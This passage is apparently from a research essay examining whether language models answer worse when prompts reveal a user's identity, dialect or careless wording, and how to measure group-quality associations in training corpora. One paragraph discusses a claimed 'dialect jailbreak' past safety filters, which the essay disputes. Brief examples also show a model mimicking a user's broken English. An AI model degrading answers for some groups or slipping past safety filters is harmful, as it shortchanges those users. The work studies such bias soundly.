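Some of Claude's answers in the biography study look like the same confusion. When a less educated foreign user asked about beating inflation, Claude replied in broken English that people in "my village" don't worry about such things. Here the model is imitating a character it has built from the biography, which can happen even if the documents that mention the group aren't of poor quality. Researchers can check for this by counting answers in the user's voice and analysing them separately.

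### Distraction by irrelevant text

Distraction, which a Slashdot commenter suggested as an explanation for DeepSeek-R1's behavior, could also affect these tests, since a biography adds irrelevant text whichever group it mentions. This *distraction explanation* is the null hypothesis for all the studies above, and a control with no added text can't rule it out.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether notes about the user affect a model's answers more than irrelevant text does. The study added stored notes to the prompts of five models and measured how often their answers left out important content. Some notes described the user's traits, and others were irrelevant lines of the same length. Gemini left out important content 16% of the time without notes and 28% with irrelevant ones, and notes about the user raised the rate by another 10 points. More than half of the apparent effect of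 describing the user to Gemini therefore came from simply adding text. Notes about the user had a significant effect beyond that of irrelevant text in Gemini, DeepSeek and Haiku, but not in the other two models.

Zhang and colleagues provide a rougher comparison for accuracy. Adding "I was born in 1985" to TruthfulQA questions changed Llama 3.3's accuracy by 2.1 points, and adding "As a father" changed it by 0.9. In their main test, accuracy for each of the 18 identities differed from the mean across identities by an average of 0.9 points. A birth year reveals the user's age, so the sentence doesn't purely test the effect of adding irrelevant text, but few people would expect being born in 1985 to matter more than religion or race.

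The amount of text may matter too. Vijjini and colleagues put two to ten identity details in one prompt and found that accuracy gradually fell as the number rose. This is consistent with the extra text distracting the model, although several separate biases could also add up to the same decline.

A distraction control for Gupta and colleagues' prompts would keep the opening about assisting a developer "with this background" and follow it with facts of similar length that point to no group, such as the developer's desk and preferred keyboard. It would need several versions, since a single harmless sentence can shift accuracy by two points. The irrelevant text also mustn't suggest an answer, because *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) found that notes that resembled the topic but were wrong substantially reduced accuracy. The effect of the group is then the difference in accuracy between the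 identity prompts and the irrelevant ones, rather than prompts with no added text.

### What a gap in these tests can show

With that control and enough runs, a test of this kind can show that the stated identity caused the gap. It can't show why, because all four explanations predict a gap. Claude's 26-point drop for the less educated Iranian, for example, could fit any of them. Text about such people may contain weak science (co-occurrence), or there may be very little of it (scarcity). Claude may have learned from news about weapons to distrust Iranians (inferred badness), or a developer may have restricted what it tells them (directive). The refusals about nuclear power fit the last two explanations better, but the accuracy figures alone are consistent with all four.

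Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to tell true answers from false ones using Llama 3.3's internal activations. The probes' accuracy stayed at 86% to 87% whichever identity the prompt stated, so the model apparently kept the relevant knowledge but sometimes failed to use it. The co-occurrence explanation requires this, but explanations based on inferred badness, a directive or distraction are also compatible with it.

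In the three model families that Vijjini and colleagues examined, the spread of MMLU scores across identities grew most during instruction tuning, from 1.54 to 2.21 points in one model. Instruction tuning may not be the cause, however. The researchers caution that the base models may show little spread because they do poorly overall. The test also had only 285 questions, so one point is about three questions, and chance alone would produce some spread.

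Opposite results in two models are more informative. Under the hidden-quality formula, the direction of the effect depends only on whether the mention ratio is above or below 1, and the idealised post-training described earlier can't reverse it. Gemini and GPT-OSS were probably trained on much of the same web text and public code, so the ratio for Brazilian developers should be on the same side of 1 for both. Shared text alone therefore can't explain why every persona lowered Gemini's score and raised GPT-OSS's.

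The co-occurrence explanation could survive if the companies filtered their data very differently, or if post-training rewarded answers differently depending on the cue. It is simpler to suppose that the persona sentence itself, whatever group it names, affects the two models differently. The same reversal appears elsewhere:

- Vijjini and colleagues found that stating any identity lowered GPT-3.5's MMLU score and raised GPT-4o's.
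- The less educated Iranian biography lowered Claude's TruthfulQA score from 78% to 66% and raised Llama 3's from 44% to 50%.
- In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), persona prompts raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 10.4 points but lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from the same developer. The study suggests that a persona may simply prompt the smaller model to answer more carefully.

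Comparing personas with each other is a better test of group effects, because the difference between two personas doesn't depend on the neutral prompt's score. The next table gives Gupta and colleagues' results, averaged by attribute, as percentage-point changes from the neutral prompt.

| Personas | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | −2.2 | +4.3 |
| Senior | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| Brazilian | −2.0 | +4.0 |
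| Indian | −1.7 | +4.5 |
| Spanish | −1.2 | +5.2 |
| Women | −1.6 | +4.8 |
| Men | −1.5 | +4.2 |
| Non-binary | −1.9 | +4.6 |

The order of the groups is partly the same for both models. Both did worse for junior developers than for senior ones, and both did best for Spanish developers and worst for Brazilian ones, but they shared no order for gender. Learning from the same text could well produce the shared orders, even if adding a persona helps one model and harms the other.

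The agreement is weak evidence, however. The junior–senior difference in Gemini is about three standard errors, the clearest result in the table. But "junior" describes skill, and Gemini may write simpler programs for a beginner. For nationality, two models would rank three countries identically one time in six by chance. GPT-OSS also left more responses unfinished for Brazilian personas (an average of 209) than for Indian (201) or Spanish ones (199), and these counts could account for much of its ranking.

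## Dialect, register and careless wording in the prompt

One person usually writes a whole forum post or source file, so a sloppy opening tends to be followed by a sloppy ending. A model that predicts such text well should therefore match the quality of its prompt. If models imitate quality at all, the effect should be easiest to find when the prompt is carelessly worded, because the prompt is then itself low-quality text and not just a statement of who the user is.

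The hidden-quality formula gives the same prediction. Wording replaces the group cue, and the mention ratio becomes the wording's frequency in poor documents divided by its frequency in good ones. A prompt can contain many signs of carelessness, and if they are independent, their ratios multiply. In the invented example, 20% of the documents were poor and the model erred in 18% of cases. Five signs that are each twice as common in poor documents would multiply the odds of low quality by 32, from 0.25 to 8, which would raise P(low) to 0.89 and the error rate to 46%. Real signs overlap, so the rise would be smaller, but more careless wording should still mean more errors.

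Wording can also affect an answer because the model misunderstands the request, or because it infers who is speaking and treats that person differently. A drop in quality after a careless or dialectal prompt is evidence of imitation only if these causes can't explain it.

### Buggy code in the prompt

Codex writes worse code after buggy prompts, which looks like imitation, but the bugs may have confused the model instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* argues that confusion is unlikely to be a large factor, because the researchers chose bugs they expected to be common on GitHub, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. The buggy code also compiles and often runs without errors.

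Some later results are harder to interpret. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four models the first part of a program, with or without a potential bug. On one set of problems, the bug cut the share of correct programs from 41–55% to 0.5–3%, below the 4–9% the models achieved with no partial code. But a correct completion had to work around the bug, so a model that overlooked it would fail even if the rest of its code was flawless. The paper suggests that this may have happened. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2025) found that models completing bug-prone code were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code, but such code may just be harder to complete.

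A more recent experiment found no clear effect. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, took 200 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and showed six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, either the vulnerable version or the patched one. They then asked the models to write a function for a different problem in the same programming style, and a language model judged whether the new function was vulnerable. On average, 48.7% of the new functions were vulnerable after a vulnerable example and 45.4% after a patched one. All six models wrote vulnerable functions more often after a vulnerable example, by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points, but the difference wasn't significant for any of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that models don't learn vulnerabilities from examples in their context.

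The data don't support so firm a conclusion. With 200 functions per condition, the standard error of each model's difference is about 5 points, so the test could reliably detect only effects of about 14 points or more. If we pool the six models and treat their responses as independent, the average difference of 3.3 points has a standard error of about 2 and a 95% interval from about −1 to +7 points.

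Wu and colleagues also report that each model produced an average of 47.8 vulnerabilities that appeared only after the vulnerable example, and 31.2 that appeared only after the patched one. This implies a difference of 16.6 functions in 200, or 8.3 points, which doesn't match the paper's other figures. Either one set of figures is wrong or the two sets count different things.

The cue in this experiment was also weak. A security patch often changes only a line or two, so both versions of a function may look equally professional. The experiment therefore tests whether one particular flaw carries over to new code, and provides weaker evidence about whether generally careless code leads to more careless code. Post-training could also explain why Codex showed a clearer effect than these newer models. Running the same buggy and clean prompts on a base model and its assistant version would test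 that.

### Vague requests for code

Unlike a code file, which often has one author, a chat has two, so the quality of the answer may differ from that of the question. On a programming forum, for example, an expert may carefully answer a beginner's careless question. A model that has learned this pattern should be less likely to match the quality of a user's request. How much it does so depends on how closely the quality of questions and answers is related in the training data.

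Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, tested ten models on 165 Python tasks, covering 33 types of security weakness. Each task had four versions of similar length, none with any instructions about security:

- **Level 0** gives a precise and complete specification, as an expert engineer might.
- **Level 1** leaves some edge cases for the model to work out.
- **Level 2** omits details such as data types, parameter validation and error handling.
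- **Level 3** gives only general business requirements, and some of them conflict.

The table shows the percentage of working solutions that were vulnerable. The last row weights the study's eight categories by the number of weakness types in each.

| Kind of weakness | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of exceptional conditions | 23.1 | 26.9 | 32.7 | 58.6 |
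| Access control | 13.6 | 15.0 | 27.8 | 49.8 |
| Protection mechanisms, such as cryptography | 31.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| Injection and similar flaws | 31.3 | 32.6 | 27.1 | 30.8 |
| All 33 types | 20.1 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 35.3 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a precise prompt puts the model in an "engineering" mindset, while a vague one leads it to the simplest implementation. The first half of this explanation is close to quality imitation, but missing information fits the pattern better. The two largest rises are in access control, which depends on rules the request must supply, and in exception handling, which the Level 2 prompts omit. Injection flaws are a typical beginner's mistake, so a model imitating beginners should make more of them, but their rate hardly changes. About 11 points of the 15-point overall rise come between Levels 2 and 3, where the contradictions appear.

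Two further results support this reading. Wang and colleagues reworded every prompt in two ways without changing its information, once with synonyms and different sentence structures and once with the requirements reordered. No category's rate at any level changed by more than 6 points. They also had the models review their own code as security experts. At Level 3, this reduced access-control flaws from 49.8% to 42.4%, still far above the 14.6% at Level 0 with the same review. If the models had only been imitating a novice, the review should have removed more of the gap, but even an expert can't enforce access rules that nobody has stated.

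The study doesn't rule out an effect of register, the style of language people use in a particular situation. The rewordings kept each prompt's level of quality, and Wang and colleagues didn't test slang or typing errors separately. A direct test would include the complete specification in careless language and the incomplete one in polished language. Raters would also have to confirm that the versions differ as intended. The paper describes such a check, but its table of agreement between raters is labelled as containing placeholder values.

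### Accuracy on questions in dialect

A prompt can be reworded in another dialect without changing the information it contains. Most of the research concerns African American English (AAE), which has its own grammatical rules and is not careless English. A model may still associate AAE with low-quality documents if that is where AAE appears in the training data.

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built the ReDial benchmark from 1,216 existing problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. They hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite the problems in their dialect, and other people checked that no essential information was lost. Across 13 models, the average pass rate was 59.7% in standard English and 52.9% in AAE. The drop was smaller for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, from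 89.2% to 86.6%, but still significant.

Some of the drop may come from memorisation, because the standard versions were taken from published benchmarks and the AAE versions were new. A fresh paraphrase in standard English would be a fairer baseline. Lin and colleagues also made artificial changes to the standard prompts, including inserting AAE features. These changes lowered performance, but less than the human rewrites did. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to conversational norms that rules can't reproduce.

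The programming problems offer a rough test of whether models write worse code in AAE because they imitate poor code from their pretraining data. Microsoft pretrained its Phi-3 models on carefully designed "textbook" data, which should contain less poor code. Without instructions to reason step by step, however, the three Phi-3 models scored 11, 13 and 36 points lower in AAE. No other model lost more than 8 points, and o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better in AAE. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the dialect matters more than exposure to poor code, although three small models from one family are weak evidence.

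GPT-4o's result may involve a different kind of imitation. Its pass rate on the planning problems fell from 78.3% in standard English to 31.2% in AAE, which accounts for about 9 of the 12 points it lost overall. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rates were 76.2% and 66.2%, so GPT-4o could evidently understand many of the AAE problems it had got wrong. Perhaps it gave conversational questions quick conversational answers and skipped the working. Comparing the lengths of its answers would help test this. Step-by-step reasoning widened GPT-4's overall gap from 7 to 12 points, so it isn't a general remedy.

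Newer models still reason less well in AAE. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on a modified version of ReDial, and found this gap in every family and size.

Yang also tested whether tokenization causes the accuracy gap, since tokenizers split AAE into slightly more pieces per word. She had nine models process every prompt character by character. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so tokenization doesn't explain it.

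### Do the models misunderstand?

A separate model for comparing texts gave AAE tweets and their standard-English versions an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated documents. Yang takes this as evidence that models recognise the two versions as equivalent. But this was a small model that she didn't test on the reasoning problems. Solving those takes more than recognising general similarity, because two versions of a problem can be almost identical and still differ in one condition that determines the answer.

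Other studies do find signs of misunderstanding. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six models label the sentiment of posts in AAE and standard English. Translation errors could make the labels disagree, so the study excluded posts whose label changed between two AAE versions, but 82% to 95% of the disagreement remained. The models may have misread the posts, or the dialect may have made the same content seem more negative or positive.

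*DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even models such as Claude Opus 4.1 struggle to identify English dialects, and argues that a model can't reliably understand a request if it can't identify the dialect. The inference is doubtful, because many people understand dialects they couldn't name. A model that can't name a dialect may also still have information about it. Using the models' internal activations, Yang could tell with over 98% accuracy whether a prompt was in AAE or standard English, though this is easier than choosing among many dialects. A model therefore has the information it would need to imitate a register or infer who is speaking, whether or not it uses that information.

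### Inferences about the speaker

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on texts in African American English (AAE) or standard English and compared the adjectives the models predicted for the speaker. The adjectives most strongly associated with AAE included "lazy", "ignorant" and "dirty", although the texts never mentioned race. The associations were stronger when the text had more features of AAE.

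A model might respond this way to any unusual text. Hofmann and colleagues therefore tested garbled standard English and measured its *perplexity*, which is higher the less predictable a text is to the model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

The garbled text had higher perplexity than AAE but evoked the stereotypes less, so unfamiliar wording alone can't explain the associations. However, the experiment measured associations with a speaker, and a model can make these without giving worse answers. The same control has not yet shown whether AAE lowers accuracy more than equally unpredictable noise does.

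Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback, associated only positive adjectives with African Americans when the prompt named the group, and only negative ones when the prompt was written in the dialect. Post-training may change how a model responds to a group's name without changing how it responds to the group's language. A test whose prompts only state the user's identity could miss a gap that appears when people write naturally.

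Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, added a question with a yes-or-no or numerical answer to each, and gave the result to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions concerned medical advice, legal rights, state benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. In some of these areas, responses to Black and White users differed significantly on more than half of questions.

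The researchers measured whether answers were consistent across groups, not whether they were correct. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, so small influences could easily change the answer. The conversations differed in topic as well as style, and a discussion of religion or illness could influence the next answer regardless of how the user writes. Rewriting each conversation in a neutral style would help separate the two, because any remaining differences would have to come from the content.

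### Dialect and stated identity compared

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, directly compared the effects of stated identity and dialect. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said he was Black, White or Singaporean. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singlish (Singaporean English) or standard English.

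Gemma failed to complete the sentence far more often when users said they were Black than when the instruction was in AAE. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" because they believe dialect bypasses safety filters that react to explicit mentions of identity, but their counts suggest a more mundane explanation. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were refusals on policy grounds. The others were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, which is a reasonable response to half a sentence. There were 630 evasions for users who said they were Black, 116 for AAE, 95 for plain standard English and 16 for Singlish. AAE therefore avoided a problem that the stated identity had caused, but it did no better than a request in plain standard English.

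Haq and Saldías also measured how closely the completions resembled the original Wikipedia text. AAE scored about the same as plain standard English, and Singlish scored slightly higher, so neither dialect appeared to lower quality. But this is a poor test of imitation, because only the instruction was in dialect and the fragment the model had to continue was still in encyclopedic style. Similarity to Wikipedia also doesn't measure correctness, and a one-sentence completion leaves little room for careless work.

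Assistants don't usually imitate dialect in their replies. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found that models could recognise features of AAE when asked, but overwhelmingly replied to AAE conversations in a mainstream register. Post-training may have suppressed this imitation. A reply in perfect standard English can still contain a poor solution, so the register of a reply doesn't indicate its quality.

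### Controls that separate the causes

To test whether the model misunderstands a request, a researcher can ask it to restate the request in standard English before answering, and have people check the restatement. If the model restates the request correctly but still answers worse than it does for a standard prompt, misunderstanding is unlikely to be the cause. The original wording has to stay in the context, because removing it would also remove any style the model might imitate and any information about the speaker. The model should restate the standard prompts too, since restating may itself improve the answers.

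To test whether dialect matters beyond being hard to predict, a researcher can garble standard English prompts until their perplexity matches that of the dialect versions. The noise must leave numbers and conditions intact, or the task itself changes. It should also look like a transmission fault, because ordinary typing errors may lead the model to imitate a careless writer. A separate set of prompts in casual standard English, with no dialect features, can show how much informality alone matters.

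A researcher can also keep the dialect and explicitly ask for expert work. If the model is imitating the quality of documents in that register, the request should reduce the gap in answer quality between the dialects. It may not remove the gap, since instructions to write correct code helped Codex only a little. The prompts in the standard dialect need the same request, because the researcher is testing whether the gap shrinks.

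| Test | If the model misunderstands | If it imitates quality | If it reacts to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect prompt, correctly restated | Gap closes | Gap remains, perhaps smaller | Gap remains |
| Standard prompt with matched noise | Similar drop in accuracy | Little drop | Little drop |
| Casual standard English | Little drop | Drop | Little drop |
| Dialect prompt with a request for expert work | Gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap mostly remains |

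These tests need more data than a simple comparison. Suppose a control halves a 7-point gap, which is about the average in ReDial. Detecting that change 80% of the time would take about 6,300 independent responses in each of four conditions: standard and dialect prompts, each with and without the control. ReDial has only 1,216 problems. Paired comparisons would need fewer responses, but repeated answers to one problem can't fully replace new problems.

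## How to measure document quality around mentions of a group

Prompt tests measure what a model does, whether the cue is a name, a biography or a dialect. The co-occurrence explanation also makes a claim about the training data, and anyone can check that claim if the developer has published the data. The quantity to estimate is the mention ratio, which compares how often poor and good documents of the same kind mention the group. The work has six steps:

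1. Choose a public corpus and a model trained on it.
2. Find the documents that mention the group and discard false matches.
3. Grade documents for quality.
4. Sort the documents by kind, such as news, forum posts or code.
5. Estimate the mention ratio for each kind, with a confidence interval.
6. Predict the quality gap from the ratio and test the model.

### Choosing a corpus

Dolma 3 is a good corpus for this measurement, because the Allen Institute for AI has released the corpus and the Olmo 3 models trained on it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, from which the developers drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion. About 76% of the mix is web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code from GitHub.

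The web pages in Dolma 3 are all in English. For other languages, a researcher could use FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) made 1.5 terabytes of its Italian, German, Swiss German and French text searchable. They used a version that the SwissAI project had filtered for its own language model. For code, a researcher could use The Stack v2, a collection of GitHub repositories that is also the source of Dolma 3's code.

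### Finding the mentions

Scanning trillions of tokens for each query is impractical, so the search needs an index. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) lists several tools for this, including infini-gram and WIMBD.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts phrases with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. This takes about 20 milliseconds in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The tool can also retrieve documents that contain a combination of terms, such as "Tibet" or "Tibetan" together with "login" or "password", and it can store each document's source and web address. Liu and colleagues built indexes for four corpora, including the original Dolma. Their indexes take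 up 7 bytes per token, so one for the Dolma 3 training mix would take up about 42 terabytes.

WIMBD, the tool from *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), can count the documents that contain a phrase. The mention ratio requires this count rather than the number of occurrences, since a page that repeats a name 50 times is still one document. The FineWeb-2 index also finds misspellings and returns the text around each match, which helps a researcher discard false matches.

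False matches are likely to be common in code. "Tibetan", for example, is the name of a script in the Unicode character standard, so it appears in software that handles text in many languages but has nothing to do with Tibetan users. If that software is well written, these matches would make the group's documents look better than they are.

A search that works on web pages can fail badly on code. Elazar and colleagues searched ten corpora for phone numbers and checked samples of the matches by hand. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, 87% of the matches were phone numbers, compared with only 9% in The Stack, the code collection that preceded The Stack v2. A researcher should therefore check a sample of matches from each kind of document.

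Missed mentions are harder to detect, because a page can discuss Tibetans while naming only Lhasa. It makes sense to count the exact words of the prompt first, since the model responds to those, and then repeat the count with a broader list of terms.

### Grading quality

Dolma 3's developers have already scored its web pages for quality, using a small classifier trained to distinguish desirable examples from a sample of ordinary web text. The desirable examples came from chatbot conversations, instruction data and a forum where people ask for simple explanations. A high score therefore means that a page resembles these sources, which is not the kind of quality the hypothesis is about. A fluent but wrong explanation may score higher than a terse, correct bug report.

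Human graders can judge correctness directly, and they don't need to read the whole corpus. Bayes' rule gives the mention ratio within one kind of document as

mention ratio = [P(low | g) / P(high | g)] / [P(low) / P(high)]

so it is enough to grade a random sample of the documents that mention the group and a random sample of all documents of that kind. Suppose graders read 500 of each and find that 40% of the first sample and 20% of the second are poor. The ratio is then (0.4/0.6) / (0.2/0.8), or 2.7, with a 95% interval from about 2.0 to 3.5. Someone should replace the group's name with a placeholder before the graders see the text, so that their opinion of the group can't affect the grades.

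Studying rare groups or detecting small differences in quality may require more documents than people can grade, so a classifier has to grade most of them. Like human graders, the classifier may react to the group's name itself. Scoring each document twice, once with the name and once with a placeholder, would show whether it does.

Such labels can be unreliable, as an audit of a different classifier on Dolma 3 shows. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored documents with a safety classifier whose six levels run from safe to severe. They had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade 975 documents that it had labelled severe. Claude agreed with the label for only 2.7% of the documents and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms included source code.

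The audit used another model as the judge instead of people. It also covered only documents that the classifier had flagged, so it doesn't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed. The result is poor partly because severely harmful text is rare. The classifier labelled just 1% of all documents severe, so even if nearly all of those labels were wrong, it mislabelled only about 1% of the corpus this way. Poor writing is much more common, so a quality classifier with the same rate of false alarms would be right more often when it flagged a document.

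The effect on the mention ratio depends on which documents the classifier mislabels. Errors that are equally likely in every document, regardless of its quality and whether it mentions the group, make a real association look weaker. In the invented example that introduced the ratio, the true value was 2.7. If a classifier mislabelled 10% of the documents in this way, the measured ratio would be 2.1.

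If a classifier's error rate depends on whether a document mentions the group, it can create an association between the group and poor quality where none exists. Suppose a fifth of all documents are poor and the group appears in 1% of both poor and good ones, so the true ratio is 1. The classifier recognises every poor document, but it also marks as poor 20% of the good documents that mention the group and 10% of the other good documents. The measured ratio would then be about 1.4. Detecting this requires checking the labels separately for documents with and without the mention, including documents that the classifier rated as good.

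### Comparing documents of the same kind

The next table uses invented counts for a corpus that contains only news and code. Each cell gives the number of documents that mention the group, out of all documents of that kind and quality.

| Documents | Poor | Good | Mention ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 120 of 60,000 | 40 of 20,000 | 1.0 | 0.70 to 1.43 |
| Code | 2 of 20,000 | 8 of 80,000 | 1.0 | 0.21 to 4.7 |
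| Both together | 122 of 80,000 | 48 of 100,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 to 4.4 |

The association in the bottom row, which seems to be clear evidence for the co-occurrence explanation, disappears within each kind of document. The group appears in 0.2% of news articles and 0.01% of code files, whatever their quality. Three quarters of the news is poor, compared with only a fifth of the code, so the poor documents are mostly news, where people mention the group more often. A prompt that asks for code already establishes that the output should be code, so this difference between news and code is no reason to expect a model to write worse code for the group.

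For a mentions among n poor documents and b among m good ones, the interval comes from the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

SE = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

The limits are the ratio divided and multiplied by exp(1.96 · SE). When mentions are rare, the two terms 1/a and 1/b determine nearly all of this error, so a huge corpus doesn't help if it names the group only ten times. (With counts as small as those for code, an exact method would be better, but the interval would still be very wide.)

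In the earlier example, a ratio of 2.7 raised the error rate from 18% to 26%. The interval for news excludes a ratio that large, but the interval for code doesn't. Combining news and code with the Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard way to average ratios across categories, gives 1.0 with an interval from 0.71 to 1.42. News accounts for 95% of the weight, so the combined ratio provides very little evidence about code. If the true ratio for code is 1, we would need about 50 mentions in code for an 80% chance of ruling out 2.7, and about 300 for the same chance of ruling out 1.5.

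These figures assume that the documents are independent, but copies and pages made from one template are not. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, another public corpus, were duplicates. Dolma 3's developers removed near-copies from the web pages, but many pages can still come from one site. A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole sites or repositories when calculating the interval.

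Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem when comparing whole corpora. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, they pretrained models on four corpora and found that models did better on a benchmark if their corpus used words in proportions closer to the benchmark's. They call this link associational because the corpora also differed in genre and in how their developers selected text. They then varied the similarity within a single corpus while keeping the amount of training text fixed. In DCLM, a public web corpus, accuracy on the target tasks rose each time they selected text more similar to those tasks, while accuracy on other tasks showed no such trend.

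The ratio applies to a given task, so the documents being compared should match on whatever the prompt reveals without the group cue. A request for a Python login form reveals the type of document, the topic and the programming language. It doesn't reveal the author's skill or the website, and matching on those would be a mistake. If the group's name appears mostly on beginners' forums, the co-occurrence explanation predicts that the model will learn this association, and a comparison within each forum would hide it.

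Whether to match documents on date is less straightforward. Old code often follows insecure practices, and some groups may appear mostly in old code. Prompts rarely give a date, so the model could still learn to associate these groups with bad code. The ratio without matching on date therefore predicts the gap, while the ratio with matching shows whether age explains it. Dates in a web corpus are also rough. When Dolma 3's developers found near-identical pages, they kept the most recently collected copy, which may have been collected years after the text was written.

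Dolma 3 sorts its web pages into 24 topics but not by format, so a researcher would have to separate news from forums and tutorials.

### Code

A software project can name a group in several places, but the model may not see all of them together with the code:

- **The readme** often says who the software is for, but it is usually a separate file.
- **Comments and file headers** are in the same file as the code and may name an organisation or a place.
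- **Strings**, meaning pieces of text inside the program, include addresses, sample data and lists of countries or languages. Many of these say nothing about who wrote or uses the program.
- **The author's location** is usually on the author's profile page and not in the code.

Dolma 3's developers divided its code by programming language, so a project's readme and its Python files are in different parts of the corpus. They also reduced the share of Markdown, the format of most GitHub readmes, relative to Python. Unless someone joins a project's files into one document, a readme that mentions Tibet gives the model little chance to associate Tibet with the project's code. Olmo 3's pretraining used sequences of 8,192 tokens, so even within a single file, if it is very long, the header and the code at the end may fall in different sequences.

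Mentions of groups are also much rarer in code than in prose. Elazar and colleagues counted inoffensive terms for minorities and found about 15 per 100,000 tokens in The Stack, compared with 95 to 174 in four web corpora. The true difference may be larger, because some matches in code are probably false. When they measured the sentiment of sentences containing group terms, they left out The Stack because the terms there mostly didn't appear in natural language.

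A researcher can use static analysis to grade the security of the code. For a given flaw, the scan should count only files in which that flaw is possible. A file that never queries a database can't contain an SQL injection, and including thousands of such files would hide a real difference. Comparisons should also stay within one programming language, since scanners have different rules for each. Scanners can find many flaws only by following data from one file to another, which they can't do if the corpus stores each file separately. People would therefore have to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged files.

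Elazar and colleagues found many automatically generated files in The Stack, including short metadata files for the game engine Unity. A researcher should exclude such files and count each library only once, even if many projects have copied it.

For code, the share of flawed files can replace the mention ratio. If 26% of the relevant files that mention the group are flawed, compared with 18% of those that don't, a model that imitates its data faithfully should produce the same gap. This comparison doesn't require a hidden quality variable or assume that poor documents are equally flawed for every group. But even with unlimited files that don't mention the group, an 80% chance of detecting this difference requires about 240 relevant files that do. If the relevant files are those that query a database, and only one file in 20 does, the corpus would have to contain nearly 5,000 files that mention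 the group.

### How prose could affect code

Even if the group's name rarely appears in code, the model could have learned from web pages that the name tends to appear in careless writing. If it represents carelessness generally, rather than separately for essays and programs, the name could also make careless code more likely. The prompt makes this more plausible, because a phrase like "based in Tibet" is prose and resembles a web page more than a source file.

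Pages that mix prose and code can link a group to code more directly. In a programming forum, a question may name a place or an organisation and the reply may contain code, and tutorials and blog posts can also combine the two. A researcher should estimate separate ratios for source files, mixed pages and pure prose. A high ratio on mixed pages would fit the co-occurrence explanation well. If only pure prose had a high ratio, the explanation would also have to assume that the model carries the association over to code, which counting documents can't test.

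For prose, careless writing and hostile writing need separate grades, since hostility alone would support the inferred-badness explanation. A well-edited article can still be hostile to a group. Automatic sentiment scores cannot replace either grade, and they depend heavily on the method. Elazar and colleagues averaged the sentiment of whole sentences and found it neutral or slightly positive for most group terms. An earlier analysis of one corpus scored the words that most often appeared near each term and found slightly negative sentiment for most of the terms.

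### What the model saw

A count in the raw pool can be misleading because developers discard some documents and repeat others. At least two thirds of the 9.67 billion web pages in Dolma 3's pool never reached the training mix. For each topic, the developers repeated the best pages up to seven times. In one example from *Olmo 3*, they discard the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. Code tripled from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix. Minder and colleagues, who trained their own models on part of the mix, kept the repeats.

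Repeating all good documents equally wouldn't change the mention ratio, because the same share of them would mention the group. Repeating some more than others can change it. In the earlier example, the group appeared in 8 of 200 poor documents and 12 of 800 good ones. If the developer includes the best 100 documents seven times each and none of them mentions the group, the good documents count as 1,400 and the mention ratio rises from 2.7 to 4.7. A model that imitates this data would still make errors in 26% of cases with the group cue. The gap would widen only because its error rate without the cue would fall from 18% to 15%.

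Researchers should count each document as often as it appeared in training. They can do this because Dolma 3's developers have published reconstructions of the data they sampled. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the whole 5.93-trillion-token mix, while the 32-billion-parameter model stopped after 5.5 trillion tokens. Both models then trained on other data, including questions with answers, and the count should include that data too.

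### Closed corpora and the missing test

DeepSeek hasn't released R1's training data, so nobody outside the company can measure the mention ratio for Tibet or Falun Gong in the text R1 learned from. Large corpora all take much of their text from the public web, but developers filter it differently, so an open corpus can only be a proxy. Dolma 3's web pages are in English, which makes it a particularly doubtful proxy for a Chinese model. Chinese pages that mention Falun Gong may differ greatly from English ones in what censors allow and who writes them, so the English ratio could even show a difference in the wrong direction.

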